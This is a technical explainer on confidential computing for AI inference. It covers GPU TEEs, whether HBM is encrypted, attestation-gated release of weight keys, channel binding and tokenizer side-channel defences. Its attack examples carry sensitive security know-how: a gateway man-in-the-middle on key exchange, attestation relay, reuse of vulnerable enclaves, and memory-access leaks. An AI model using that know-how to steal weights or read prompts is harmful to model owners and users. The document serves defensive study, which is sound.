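Confidential mode originally covered one GPU per VM, which is too few for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that needs at least six H100s. For such models, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The driver still encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but traffic between GPUs is plaintext. NVIDIA says it removed that encryption to improve performance.

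This probably exposes prompts more than weights. Each GPU gets its share of the weights over the encrypted PCIe link when the service starts and then keeps it. When a server splits every layer across several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange activations computed from the prompt, as partial results for each token.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this data and calls this exposure an explicit trade-off between performance and security. The reply adds that the attack would be difficult because NVLink is proprietary, so equipment for decoding its signals is hard to get. The attacker would also probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disrupt the signal enough for the customer to notice. These are reasonable points about a casual intruder, but such obstacles would matter much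 less to a state intelligence agency.

Blackwell, the next generation, has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, but software support took longer. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited the B200 to one GPU per VM. A user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later reported eight B200s working with full encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists support for up to eight B200s or eight of the newer B300s.

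Blackwell can also work without the staging buffer. The TDISP standard lets a GPU that the VM has verified access the VM's private pages directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The processor and any switch between it and the GPU must also support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this approach as a future option in August 2025, and the system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 still used staging buffers.

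Models that span several servers are harder to protect. GPUDirect RDMA normally lets network cards read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. Data going to another server therefore has to pass through the VM first.

NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the boundary to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the platform, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the processors, so a model owner would depend on one chipmaker for both TEEs, whereas a Hopper system depends on NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. NVIDIA also documents a version for AI labs that control the whole host, where the lab's host software and administrators remain trusted.

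### Does HBM hold plaintext?

This encryption protects data on its way to the GPU. It does not determine whether the weights are also encrypted in HBM, where they spend nearly all their time.

NVIDIA leaves the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its Hopper H100 GPU unencrypted and relies on access control to protect it. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA considers it safe from common physical attack tools such as interposers, which sit between two components and read the signals passing through.

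Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. Chrapek and colleagues say it does. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in GPU memory, says that Hopper and Blackwell both only control access to HBM, where the weights stay in plaintext.

NVIDIA's documents don't settle whether HBM is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which sounds like HBM encryption. But this is a passing remark in a discussion of denial-of-service attacks, and their examples of connections that the design should protect from interposers include PCIe and the processor's DDR memory but not HBM.

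The August 2025 release notes are a better clue. According to them, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU's package, encrypts its traffic to that memory. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, doesn't mention such encryption. This fits NVIDIA's reasoning for Hopper, that memory needs encryption when a probe can easily reach it.

Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but HBM isn't among the encrypted boundaries they list. They also found that confidential mode takes up a fixed 700 MB of a B200's memory and leaves the usable 183 GB unchanged. At the 22% overhead of the first version of SGX, counters and authentication codes would need about 40 GB, so the B200 evidently doesn't store anything similar in HBM. It could still use address-based encryption, which takes no extra space.

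The evidence suggests that GPU memory is in plaintext on Blackwell too, but it is not conclusive. Jain and colleagues are not fully reliable on this subject. They say that Hopper's confidential mode encrypts NVLink, which NVIDIA's documents contradict for the multi-GPU mode, and they argue that encrypting GPU memory would be prohibitively slow, although the RTX PRO 6000 does it. Until NVIDIA states otherwise, a model owner should assume that anyone who gets past the access controls can read the weights.

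This leaves access control as the only layer of protection. A hypervisor that manages to read a private page under AMD's SEV-SNP gets ciphertext, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw in the GPU's firewall gets the weights. A physical attacker would have to open the package and probe the memory while the chip is running, since HBM loses its contents without power. Gu and colleagues point out that this would very likely destroy the GPU, but an adversary with the $1 billion budget in the draft SL5 standard could afford to lose many GPUs.

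### Leaving the processor out

Companies that design their own accelerators can build a one-TEE system from the start. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes one such system, ITX, built for Graphcore's IPU, an AI chip. ITX adds a hardware root of trust for attestation and on-chip encryption engines that keep up with the PCIe link. The model and data stay encrypted outside the chip. Several parties can train a model together on their private data without any TEE in the host processor.

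ITX also largely avoids the HBM problem because the IPU keeps its working data in on-chip memory, but that memory is small. The GC200, the IPU in which Graphcore included experimental support for ITX, has about 900 MB of it, so holding all of Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits would take about 450 chips.

Ascend-CC (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) applies the one-TEE approach to Huawei's Ascend neural processing units (NPUs), accelerators built for neural networks. The host still manages the NPU's memory, but it cannot access a region after delegating it to a confidential task. The design encrypts the compiled operations as well as the weights and data, and it attests to each task so that the owner can tell whether the host has substituted a different model. Dhar and colleagues tested it with Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their later design, GuardAIn (2025), also protects generative AI on NPUs without trusting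 the host.

| Design | What decrypts the weights | Whom the model owner no longer has to trust | Whom the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor TEE bridged to an ordinary accelerator | The processor | The host's software, if the connection is properly guarded | Processor maker, accelerator maker, and whatever guards the connection |
| NVIDIA confidential mode | The processor, then the GPU | The host's operating system and hypervisor | NVIDIA, Intel or AMD, and the software in the VM |
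| ITX | The accelerator | The host's software and the processor maker | Graphcore |
| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn | The accelerator | The host's software and the processor maker | Huawei |

Every design in the table still requires the owner to trust the company that made the accelerator, so none protects the owner against that company or the government it answers to.

One-TEE designs are also awkward for serving language models. A normal server uses the main processor to split prompts into tokens, group requests from different users, and decide after each token what to run next. If the processor isn't trusted, splitting prompts into tokens has to move to the user's device or the accelerator, and the processor has to group and schedule requests without seeing any text. NVIDIA's design keeps all three jobs in the confidential VM, where existing serving software runs with few changes.

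## Releasing the weight key only to a verified machine

A confidential VM and its GPU start without any weights, so the model owner has to send the weights through storage, networks and host software that the operator controls. Encrypting the weights for transit is easy, but getting the decryption key to the VM without the operator obtaining it is harder. The usual solution is a key-release service, which sends the key only to a TEE whose attestation it has verified.

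### Two keys and one large file

Model owners commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a wrapping key encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The wrapping key stays inside the key-release service. The owner can store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights, because a thief who takes both still can't read either without the service.

This arrangement suits large models because the service processes only the data key, which is 32 bytes long for 256-bit AES, and not the weights. To replace the wrapping key, the owner re-encrypts the data key and leaves the encrypted weights unchanged. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a good key service never reveals the wrapping key to anyone. The service unwraps the data key itself, so access depends on its policy rather than on who has learned a secret.

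Like the GPU's session keys, a data key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are more likely than most data to exceed the limit, especially if an owner reuses a key across models. AES-GCM, for instance, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in a single message. The owner would have to split Llama 3.1 405B's 405 GB of weights into at least six messages, each with its own starting counter value.

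The owner can then distribute the encrypted weights by ordinary means. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the open-source project Tinfoil on shipping them as encrypted container images, the standard packages for cloud software. Under NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the owner can also put them inside the VM image, on attached storage, or on a server from which the VM downloads them after booting.

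The developer usually still has a plaintext copy from training, which may be easier to steal than anything in the cloud. For models that need SL4 or SL5 protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy once the encrypted one is ready.

### From launch to decryption

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follow much the same sequence:

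1. The model owner builds a VM image containing the inference server and an attestation program. It registers the image's measurement with the key-release service as an approved value.
2. The operator starts a confidential VM from that image, with the GPU in confidential mode. The hardware measures the software as the VM launches.
3. The service sends the VM a nonce, a random number that the service will accept only once.
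4. The VM generates a new key pair in private memory. It asks the processor for an attestation that includes the nonce and the public key, and it collects a signed report from the GPU for the same nonce.
5. The service checks that both signatures trace back to the chipmakers, that the certificates are still valid, that the firmware and GPU settings are acceptable, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
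6. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the VM's public key and sends it.
7. The VM recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in private memory. It sends them over the encrypted link to the GPU, which decrypts them into HBM.

The image should contain no secrets, since anyone with a copy could extract them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many models, which also means the owner rarely has to change it.

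The nonce stops an operator from reusing an old attestation. Without it, the operator could record an attestation from a properly configured machine, install older and weaker firmware, and present the recording.

Including the VM's public key in the attestation also prevents a dishonest operator from substituting its own key. If the attestation contained only the nonce, the operator could start the genuine VM, pass it the service's nonce, and receive a valid attestation. The operator could then forward that attestation with its own public key, and the service would encrypt the data key so that the operator could decrypt it. If the attestation covers the VM's public key, the service will notice the substitution. The operator can still relay the messages, but only the VM has the private key that decrypts the reply. Users can protect their prompts with an attested public key in the same way.

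The service needs attestations from both the processor and the GPU. If it checked only the GPU's, the operator could connect a genuine GPU to an ordinary VM and read the weights there before they reach the GPU. A processor attestation alone wouldn't show the owner whether the GPU was in confidential mode. Intel recommends checking both because the GPU relies on the processor's TEE to manage the data that passes between them.

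All these checks compare the machine with a list of approved values, so whoever controls the list can decide which machines get the key. In the container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the platform operator helps register the values, which is convenient because it knows its own hardware and firmware. But an operator who could add any measurement could approve its own software and get the key. To prevent this, a separate key-release authority controls the list in NVIDIA's threat model.

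### What a measurement leaves out

A matching measurement proves that the VM started with the software the owner approved, but not that the software is safe. As Imran Siddique of the confidential computing company OPAQUE points out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, if the approved application has a function for exporting weights, the attested one has it too.

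Measurements can also miss things that affect how the software behaves. Meta uses SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to run AI on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

CyberInsider describes two of these flaws. The VM loaded environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) after the hardware took the measurement, and an attacker could use them to inject code. The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could use these tables to add a fake device that read messages and encryption keys from memory. The attestation remained valid in both cases. Trail of Bits advises against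 ever trusting data outside the measurement.

Containers cause a similar problem. Many cloud services use Kubernetes, software that starts and stops containers across a group of machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a VM's launch measurement covers the Kubernetes software inside it but not the containers it will start later. Two different containers on the same machine have the same attestation, so a service that checked only the launch measurement could give one container the other's key. Confidential AI, which sells a version of Kubernetes for confidential VMs, had to add a separate way to identify each container. Its service now refuses the key to a container with a different image or different settings.

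The weights also usually arrive after launch, so the launch measurement doesn't identify the model running. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that the measured server compute a hash of the weights it loads and add it to the attestation. An auditing program inside another TEE could test the same weights, for example on a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input), and certify the scores. Users could then check the model's scores without seeing its weights.

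### Connecting the measurement to source code

Someone still has to establish what the measured software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that all parties must be able to audit the source code. If the model owner and service provider share the code only with each other, the owner can check that it protects the weights, but users can't check what happens to their prompts. Publishing the code lets users check this too. The AI company Cohere plans to publish the code behind its Model Vault service so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

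NVIDIA's guidance is less strict, saying that in practice the parties can agree on signed software, measured builds and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. It adds that source review may be appropriate for "high-assurance deployments". Protecting the weights of a leading model would surely justify such a review.

An auditor who has read the source still doesn't know whether the image was built from it, because whoever builds the image could add code. If the model owner builds it, users have to trust that it contains no code that collects their prompts, and if the service provider does, the owner has to worry that it could leak the weights. An outside attacker could also break into the build system and insert code that would run wherever the weights are in plaintext.

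The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file. One party publishes the image, and the others build it themselves and compare the results. Every stage must be reproducible, including compiling the program, packing it into a container and turning the container into a VM or enclave image, because even a timestamp added at one stage changes the hash. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the lack of reproducible images in Meta's system as a hindrance to third-party review.

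Without reproducible builds, an analyst can use a tool such as BinDiff to find the differences between two compiled versions of a program. This gives weaker evidence, because the analyst has to judge whether each difference is harmless. The parties can also use an image that an outside organisation has already built and checked, but they then have to trust that it did the work properly.

Reproducible builds don't protect against a malicious library, because everyone who includes it will get the same malicious image and the hashes will match. Build tools carry a similar risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, which showed that tools for building SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

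Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. An image for a language model server still contains a lot of code, because the server typically depends on a large framework such as PyTorch and on the GPU maker's libraries.

### Where to keep the wrapping key

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient place to keep the weight key, because it may already be able to check attestations from that cloud's TEEs. But the model owner controls the service through a cloud account, so anyone who takes over the account can get the key service to decrypt the weights. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key policy to give themselves permission to decrypt them, all without having to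 attack the TEE. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service.

The model owner can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine. Administrators at the cloud provider can then block requests but can't change the policy. The owner's administrators presumably still can, and so could someone who stole their credentials. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore seem to overstate the protection when they write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy.

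The owner also has to protect the stored keys, secure a connection over the internet and write the code that checks attestations. A mistake in that code could cause the service to accept a malicious image as the approved one.

In NVIDIA's flow, the model owner puts its keys in an "on-prem" key service, which leaves it in a weak position if the customer owns the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that when anyone other than the model owner runs the key service and only software policies protect the key, that party can decrypt the weights if it obtains the encrypted file.

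Running the key service inside a TEE protects the wrapping key from every party's administrators, because the TEE generates the key and never releases it. If the policy is part of the measured software, an administrator can't change it without changing the measurement. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's condition that the weight key never leave the TEE effectively requires this option at SL4 and SL5.

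It is also the hardest to build. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory. If the service stops, the key is lost. An owner who had also destroyed the plaintext weights would then lose the model, so in practice the owner would need several copies of the service or some other secure backup. Confidential AI runs its key service in a confidential VM, so the approach is workable for at least one vendor's product.

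| Where the key service runs | What a compromised administrator could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Change the policy and decrypt the weights outside any TEE | The owner has to trust the provider and the security of its own cloud account |
| The model owner's machine | At the cloud provider, block requests. At the model owner, change the policy | The owner has to build and secure the service |
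| Inside a TEE | Stop the service, but not read the key | The key has to survive restarts |

Wherever the service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service disconnected until a server needs to load the weights. The burden is limited because a server normally needs the key only when it starts.

### Retiring old images

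An image with a known security flaw still produces a genuine attestation. If its measurement is still on the approved list, an attacker who controls a host can start that image, wait for the service to release the key, and exploit the flaw to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. To prevent it, the model owner has to revoke an image's access to the key as soon as it retires the image.

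This is easy to overlook. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group both found that Meta's WhatsApp system did not check whether the TEE software was up to date. An attacker could have kept using a once-approved version indefinitely after researchers found it to be vulnerable. CyberInsider reports that the system also initially trusted self-reported firmware version numbers, so a machine with outdated firmware could pass as a patched one.

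NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells administrators to update the approved values whenever firmware, drivers or the VM image change. It also covers emergencies in which someone has to stop all key releases, and asks for a record of who did so and why. Its instruction to preserve the previous values when updating an image, so that administrators can roll back, needs care. Keeping a record of those values is sensible, but if they remain approved, the old image does too, even if it was replaced because of a flaw.

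Removing a measurement only prevents future key releases. A VM that is already running keeps its data key, and so does an attacker who has extracted one. If an attacker has the data key, replacing the wrapping key doesn't help. The owner has to encrypt the weights again under a new data key, and even this doesn't protect them if the attacker has already copied the old encrypted file.

### Why stolen ciphertext still matters

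Losing encrypted weights is still a risk, because a thief can store them for years and wait for a way to decrypt them. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the thief might later decrypt them through a break-in at the key service, advances in code-breaking or quantum computers.

Quantum computers probably threaten the release of the key more than the encryption of the weights. Cryptographers expect 256-bit AES to resist them well, but a large quantum computer could break the older public-key methods that many systems still use to exchange keys. The messages between the VM and the key-release service pass through the host, so an operator could record them, keep them with the encrypted weights, and recover the data key once such a computer exists. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system was exposed to this kind of attack. Newer public-key methods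 that resist quantum computers would prevent it if the owner adopts them before anyone records the messages.

By then the weights may have lost most of their commercial value, but a model that could help someone build a weapon might still be dangerous. The owner should therefore restrict access to the encrypted file too. Encryption also makes the file slightly harder to steal, because a thief can't compress it to 4 bits per weight, as they could a plaintext copy, and has to move all 405 GB.

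### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that it is for AI developers whose customers want to run models on their own infrastructure. Without it, developers have no technical way to enforce their contracts once the weights leave their data centres.

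A manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence that the key-release service should require. The developer and the custodian, who runs the service, both sign the manifest. The service has to know in advance which manifest to accept. Otherwise an attacker could write a new one, sign it with their own keys and approve their own software.

The release works much like the sequence above, with a single-use challenge and a data key encrypted for the attested VM. The standard also requires the VM to renew its permission at regular intervals. A VM that fails to renew must stop serving the model and erase its key, so a developer can withdraw access from machines that are already running. This works only if the approved software follows the rule and uses a clock that the customer can't manipulate. The key-release service must also be available for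 every renewal, which makes it harder to keep disconnected between loads.

OPAQUE's public demonstration runs the key-release service and the AI workload in one ordinary Python program, using synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique's post for the Agentic AI Foundation reports that the program released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. This is a useful check of the decision logic, but it involved no model weights and no TEE, so it didn't test the hardware protection.

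The standard's 91 automated tests have the same limitation. They all pass, but they use synthetic certificates and don't verify GPU signatures. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google. Those runs are better evidence that the standard works with real attestations, though the claim comes from the company that designed it.

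Even on real hardware, the service can't distinguish a genuine attestation from one an attacker has signed with a key extracted from a chip, so it would release the weights in response to either.

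## A trusted channel for prompts and outputs

A model owner can withhold the weights until a server proves what it is running. Users need similar proof before they send a prompt, because encrypted memory can't protect text that another machine decrypted on the way.

### Where the encryption ends

A request to a cloud service usually goes through a gateway, which checks the user's account, and a load balancer, which picks a server with spare capacity, before it reaches the machine that runs the model. If either one decrypts the TLS connection, the prompt sits in that machine's ordinary memory, where an administrator can read or log it. The user's browser still shows a secure connection, because TLS only proves that the other end holds the provider's certificate. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that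 moving a service into a confidential VM does not determine where the TLS connection ends.

A provider can fix this in two ways. It can have the load balancer forward the encrypted traffic untouched, so that TLS ends inside the VM. Or it can use a second layer of encryption around the prompt that only the TEE can remove. The gateway can then decrypt the TLS connection and read routing and billing details, but not the prompt. Alibaba Cloud's confidential inference service uses this second approach.

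### From the user's device to the TEE and back

Details vary, but a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The client, meaning the app on the user's device, generates a new key pair and a nonce. It sends the nonce and the public key to the service.
2. The TEE generates its own key pair in private memory. It returns its public key with an attestation that covers both that key and the nonce.
3. The client checks the chipmaker's signature and looks up the measurement in a public log of software releases.
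4. The client checks that the key in the attestation is the one in use on this connection.
5. Both sides derive a session key, and the client encrypts the prompt with it.
6. The TEE decrypts the prompt in private memory, runs the model, and encrypts the reply with the session key.

Nobody should be able to edit the log in step 3 unnoticed. If the provider instead listed approved measurements on its website, it could show one user a different list and send that user's prompts to a special build. Such a log would keep a permanent record of the special build.

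Confer, a private AI assistant from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, follows this pattern. In its design, published in 2026, the client connects using Noise, a family of key-exchange protocols, and the TEE returns its attestation during the exchange. The client checks the signature, the key and the measurement, which must match a release in a public log.

All of this relies on the client doing the checks. A provider that delivers its client as a web page could change the page to skip them.

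### What a substituted key would do

Step 4 protects prompts in the same way that an attested public key protects the weight key. A Diffie-Hellman exchange with very small numbers shows what could happen without it. Each side picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23. The client picks 6 and sends 8. The TEE picks 15 and sends 19. Each then raises the value it received to its own secret power:

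19<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 2 and 8<sup>15</sup> mod 23 = 2

Both now have the secret 2. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who saw only 8 and 19 couldn't work it out.

Suppose an attacker controls the gateway, and the attestation covers only the nonce. The gateway picks its own secret, 13, and sends the client 21 instead of 19, along with the TEE's genuine attestation. The client computes 21<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 18, and the gateway gets the same number from 8<sup>13</sup> mod 23. The gateway separately agrees on the secret 7 with the TEE. It decrypts each prompt with 18, reads it, re-encrypts it with 7 and forwards it. The user has no reason to suspect anything, because the replies are correct and come from a genuine TEE.

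If the attestation also covers the TEE's public value, the attestation contains a hash of 19. The client has received 21, so the check fails and the client sends nothing. The gateway could pass on the real 19, but then the shared secret would be 2, which the gateway can't compute without knowing 6 or 15. Tying an attestation to the connection like this is called channel binding.

### Which key to bind

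A TLS server uses a long-lived authentication key to sign the start of each connection, proving its identity, and a fresh key pair, like the 15 and 19 above, to produce the session's secret. Many designs attest only the authentication key. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), an early example, put the binding information in the server's certificate to keep changes to TLS software small.

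However, anyone who copies the authentication key out of the TEE can use it to sign their own fresh key. The attestation still matches the authentication key, so the client accepts 21.

This has become a serious dispute. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes tests of seven ways to bind an attestation to a TLS connection while the two sides are still setting it up. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that an attacker could relay another machine's attestation in all seven. *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems.

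However, the attacker needs the private TLS key used during attestation, according to OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 33697* (2026), the entry for the flaw in a system called Cocos AI. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that stealing such a key would take a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues disagree, because the key might be guessable if the VM generated it from poor random numbers. They cite a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success, but they don't claim that anyone has used it to break an attested connection.

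They advise attesting after the connection is set up, when the attestation can cover a value derived from the finished session. Privasys, one affected vendor, moved to this approach in September 2026. Early that month, the draft still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), from the end of the month, suggests that Contrast 1.16.0 fixes the problem.

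TLSLatch, a system by Gu, Chen and colleagues, binds the attestation to the fresh public value of each connection. A program on the user's device lets the first message through and holds back everything else until it has checked the attestation. Existing applications and TLS software need no changes. For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 57–66% less time than a gateway that wraps the application's TLS connection in a second encrypted tunnel.

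An attacker with the server's long-lived key would gain nothing from it here, provided that the fresh private value stays in the TEE. Stealing one fresh value would expose only one session. Sardar and colleagues, however, argue that the attestation must cover a secret shared by both ends, so a public value would presumably not satisfy them. TLSLatch also has a faster batch mode that checks many connections at once, sometimes after the prompts have been sent. A late check can reveal an attack but not prevent it, so this mode is a poor choice for medical records.

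### Stanford's chat protocol

In 2025, Stanford researchers Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a complete channel from a laptop to an H100 in confidential mode. Their paper, *Mind the Trust Gap*, describes a protocol that exchanges new keys for every session, attests both the processor and the GPU, encrypts and signs messages, and numbers them to prevent replay. Because the session keys are temporary, someone who later steals a long-term key can't decrypt old conversations.

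Attestation added 2–6 seconds at the start of each chat, partly because it involved contacting both Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services. Encrypting the messages took only milliseconds. Most of the remaining cost came from the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU, and it depended heavily on the model's size:

| Model size | Test | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 4–16 requests at a time | 28.5% slowdown |
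| 8 billion | 4–16 requests at a time | 4.6% slowdown |
| 32 billion | Average over batches of 1–128 | 0.3% fewer queries per second |
| 32 billion | Prompts of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% more latency |

Larger models spend more time computing for each transfer, so transfers take up a smaller share of the total time. The overhead rose significantly at batches of 32 or more. Biderman and colleagues consider such batches unusual in interactive chat, but a busy service has good reason to run them because they use expensive GPUs more efficiently.

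The prototype is more useful for its timings than as evidence of security. Nobody has audited the code, and the demonstration ran on Azure with closed-source VM software, so users still had to trust Microsoft. The researchers also computed and published the expected measurement themselves. It is unclear from their description whether the attestation covers the TEE's session key, the check that stops the gateway in the example above.

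### The tokenizer's memory accesses

Once the prompt is inside the TEE, the host can't read it but may be able to see which memory addresses the program reads. The tokenizer, which splits the prompt into tokens, is especially exposed to this side channel.

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer breaks each word into characters, then repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces according to a table of ranked pairs. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "_BPE", where the underscore marks a space. The tokenizer looks up the four characters and then the pairs "_B", "BP" and "PE". It merges "_B" and "PE", and stops when no further merge is possible.

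The tables stay at the same addresses while the server runs. Someone who has worked out which entry is at which address can therefore follow the merges and reconstruct the text without decrypting anything. The TDXRay attack did this on Intel TDX and recovered prompts that were over 90% similar to the originals.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides such patterns. In the square-root version, the program shuffles the table and some dummy entries into a secret order. When it reads an entry, it keeps a copy in a small store called a stash, which it scans in full on every lookup. If it needs the same entry again, it uses the copy and reads an unused dummy from the table. An observer sees one new position each time, so they can't tell repeats from new entries. After a fixed number of lookups, the program must reshuffle the whole table.

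That reshuffling is very slow. In tests with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, square-root ORAM made tokenization 3.6 times slower without the reshuffles and 114 times slower with them. A tree-based design made it 19 times slower. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU made it 632 times slower, because GPUs handle its branching steps badly.

The tokenizer's tables never change, so OTRO keeps many copies of them, each shuffled differently, and reshuffles used copies in the background while others serve lookups. For Llama 3.1 8B, each copy handles 16,000 lookups, or about 1,030 tokens at 15.5 lookups per token, and the 29 copies together cover roughly 30,000 tokens. OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks so that the processor can tokenize one chunk while the GPU works on the previous one.

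With 100,000-word prompts, Llama 3.1 8B produced its first token 2.4% sooner using OTRO than using an unprotected tokenizer. With 2,000-word prompts, OTRO roughly doubled the wait on the models where it worked best, though only to about 260 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues say OTRO matches an unprotected tokenizer on "production-scale prompts", which is fair for long documents but not for ordinary chat messages.

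The comparison also slightly favors OTRO. The researchers turned off the tokenizer's word cache in every test, including the unprotected ones, because cache hits leak information. In the test under realistic load, OTRO handled 4.40 requests a second and the unprotected server handled 4.45. But the unprotected server also didn't overlap tokenization with GPU work, which would presumably have made it faster.

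The extra copies take 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, depending on the model, which is little for a server. But Gemma 3 4B processes prompts too quickly for the reshuffling to keep up, so on long prompts the first token took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. Replies need protection too, since turning tokens back into text uses another table. OTRO uses a tree-based ORAM for that table, which adds less than 1% to the time per token because the model produces tokens slowly.

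### Looking up embeddings

After tokenization, the model turns each token's number into an embedding, a long list of values that represents the token. It normally reads the embedding from a row in a table, and the row's address reveals the token.

*Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this kind of leak in an Intel SGX enclave and prevents it with Deep Hash Embedding, an existing technique that computes the embedding instead of looking it up. Hash functions turn the token's number into several values, and a small neural network turns those into the embedding. The program reads the same memory addresses whatever the token is, so an attacker who sees them can't use them to identify the token.

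On GPT-2, an old and small language model, this was up to 1.32 times faster than ORAM at processing prompts and added 2–5% overhead compared with no protection. However, it replaces part of the model, so the owner has to fine-tune the model afterwards. Umar and colleagues report output quality comparable to the original model's.

These tests ran on CPUs, not GPUs. On a server with a confidential GPU, the embedding table would normally be in HBM, where Lee and colleagues assume the host can't see access patterns. If they are right, the tokenizer is the more urgent problem on such servers. Umar and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that the user's device tokenizes the prompt. Tokenizing there would make OTRO unnecessary, and it is often practical because even companies with secret models tend to publish their tokenizers.

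### What the channel leaves exposed

Encryption doesn't hide a message's length, which can reveal a lot about the message. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 real chat prompts and asked how well an observer who knew the whole list could identify one. Identifying a prompt exactly takes log<sub>2</sub>(20,000) = 14.29 bits of information, and its length in bytes supplied 8.75 of them. The missing 5.54 bits are equivalent to choosing among about 46 prompts. If the observer could also count the tokenizer's lookups, only about three would remain. OTRO adds dummy lookups to hide the count, which brings the number back to about 46.

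A real observer doesn't have a list of every possible prompt, so this test exaggerates the danger for most text, though it is more realistic for standard forms or known documents. Lee and colleagues suggest sorting requests into broad length groups. Padding every prompt to the maximum length would hide more, but for Llama 3.1 it would require about 2 million lookups per request, which would take nearly two minutes at the speed they measured.

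OTRO may also leak the length of each word through the small buffer in which the tokenizer merges characters. This leak deserves more attention than Lee and colleagues give it. They dismiss it because an observer already knows the prompt's length, but knowing that a prompt is 500 bytes long doesn't tell the observer that its first word has nine letters and its second has four.

The host also sees when requests arrive and how long they take. If the service streams its replies one token at a time, the size of each encrypted packet can indicate the token's length. The gateway usually has the user's account and network address, so a provider that can't read a message may still know who sent it, when, and roughly how long it was.

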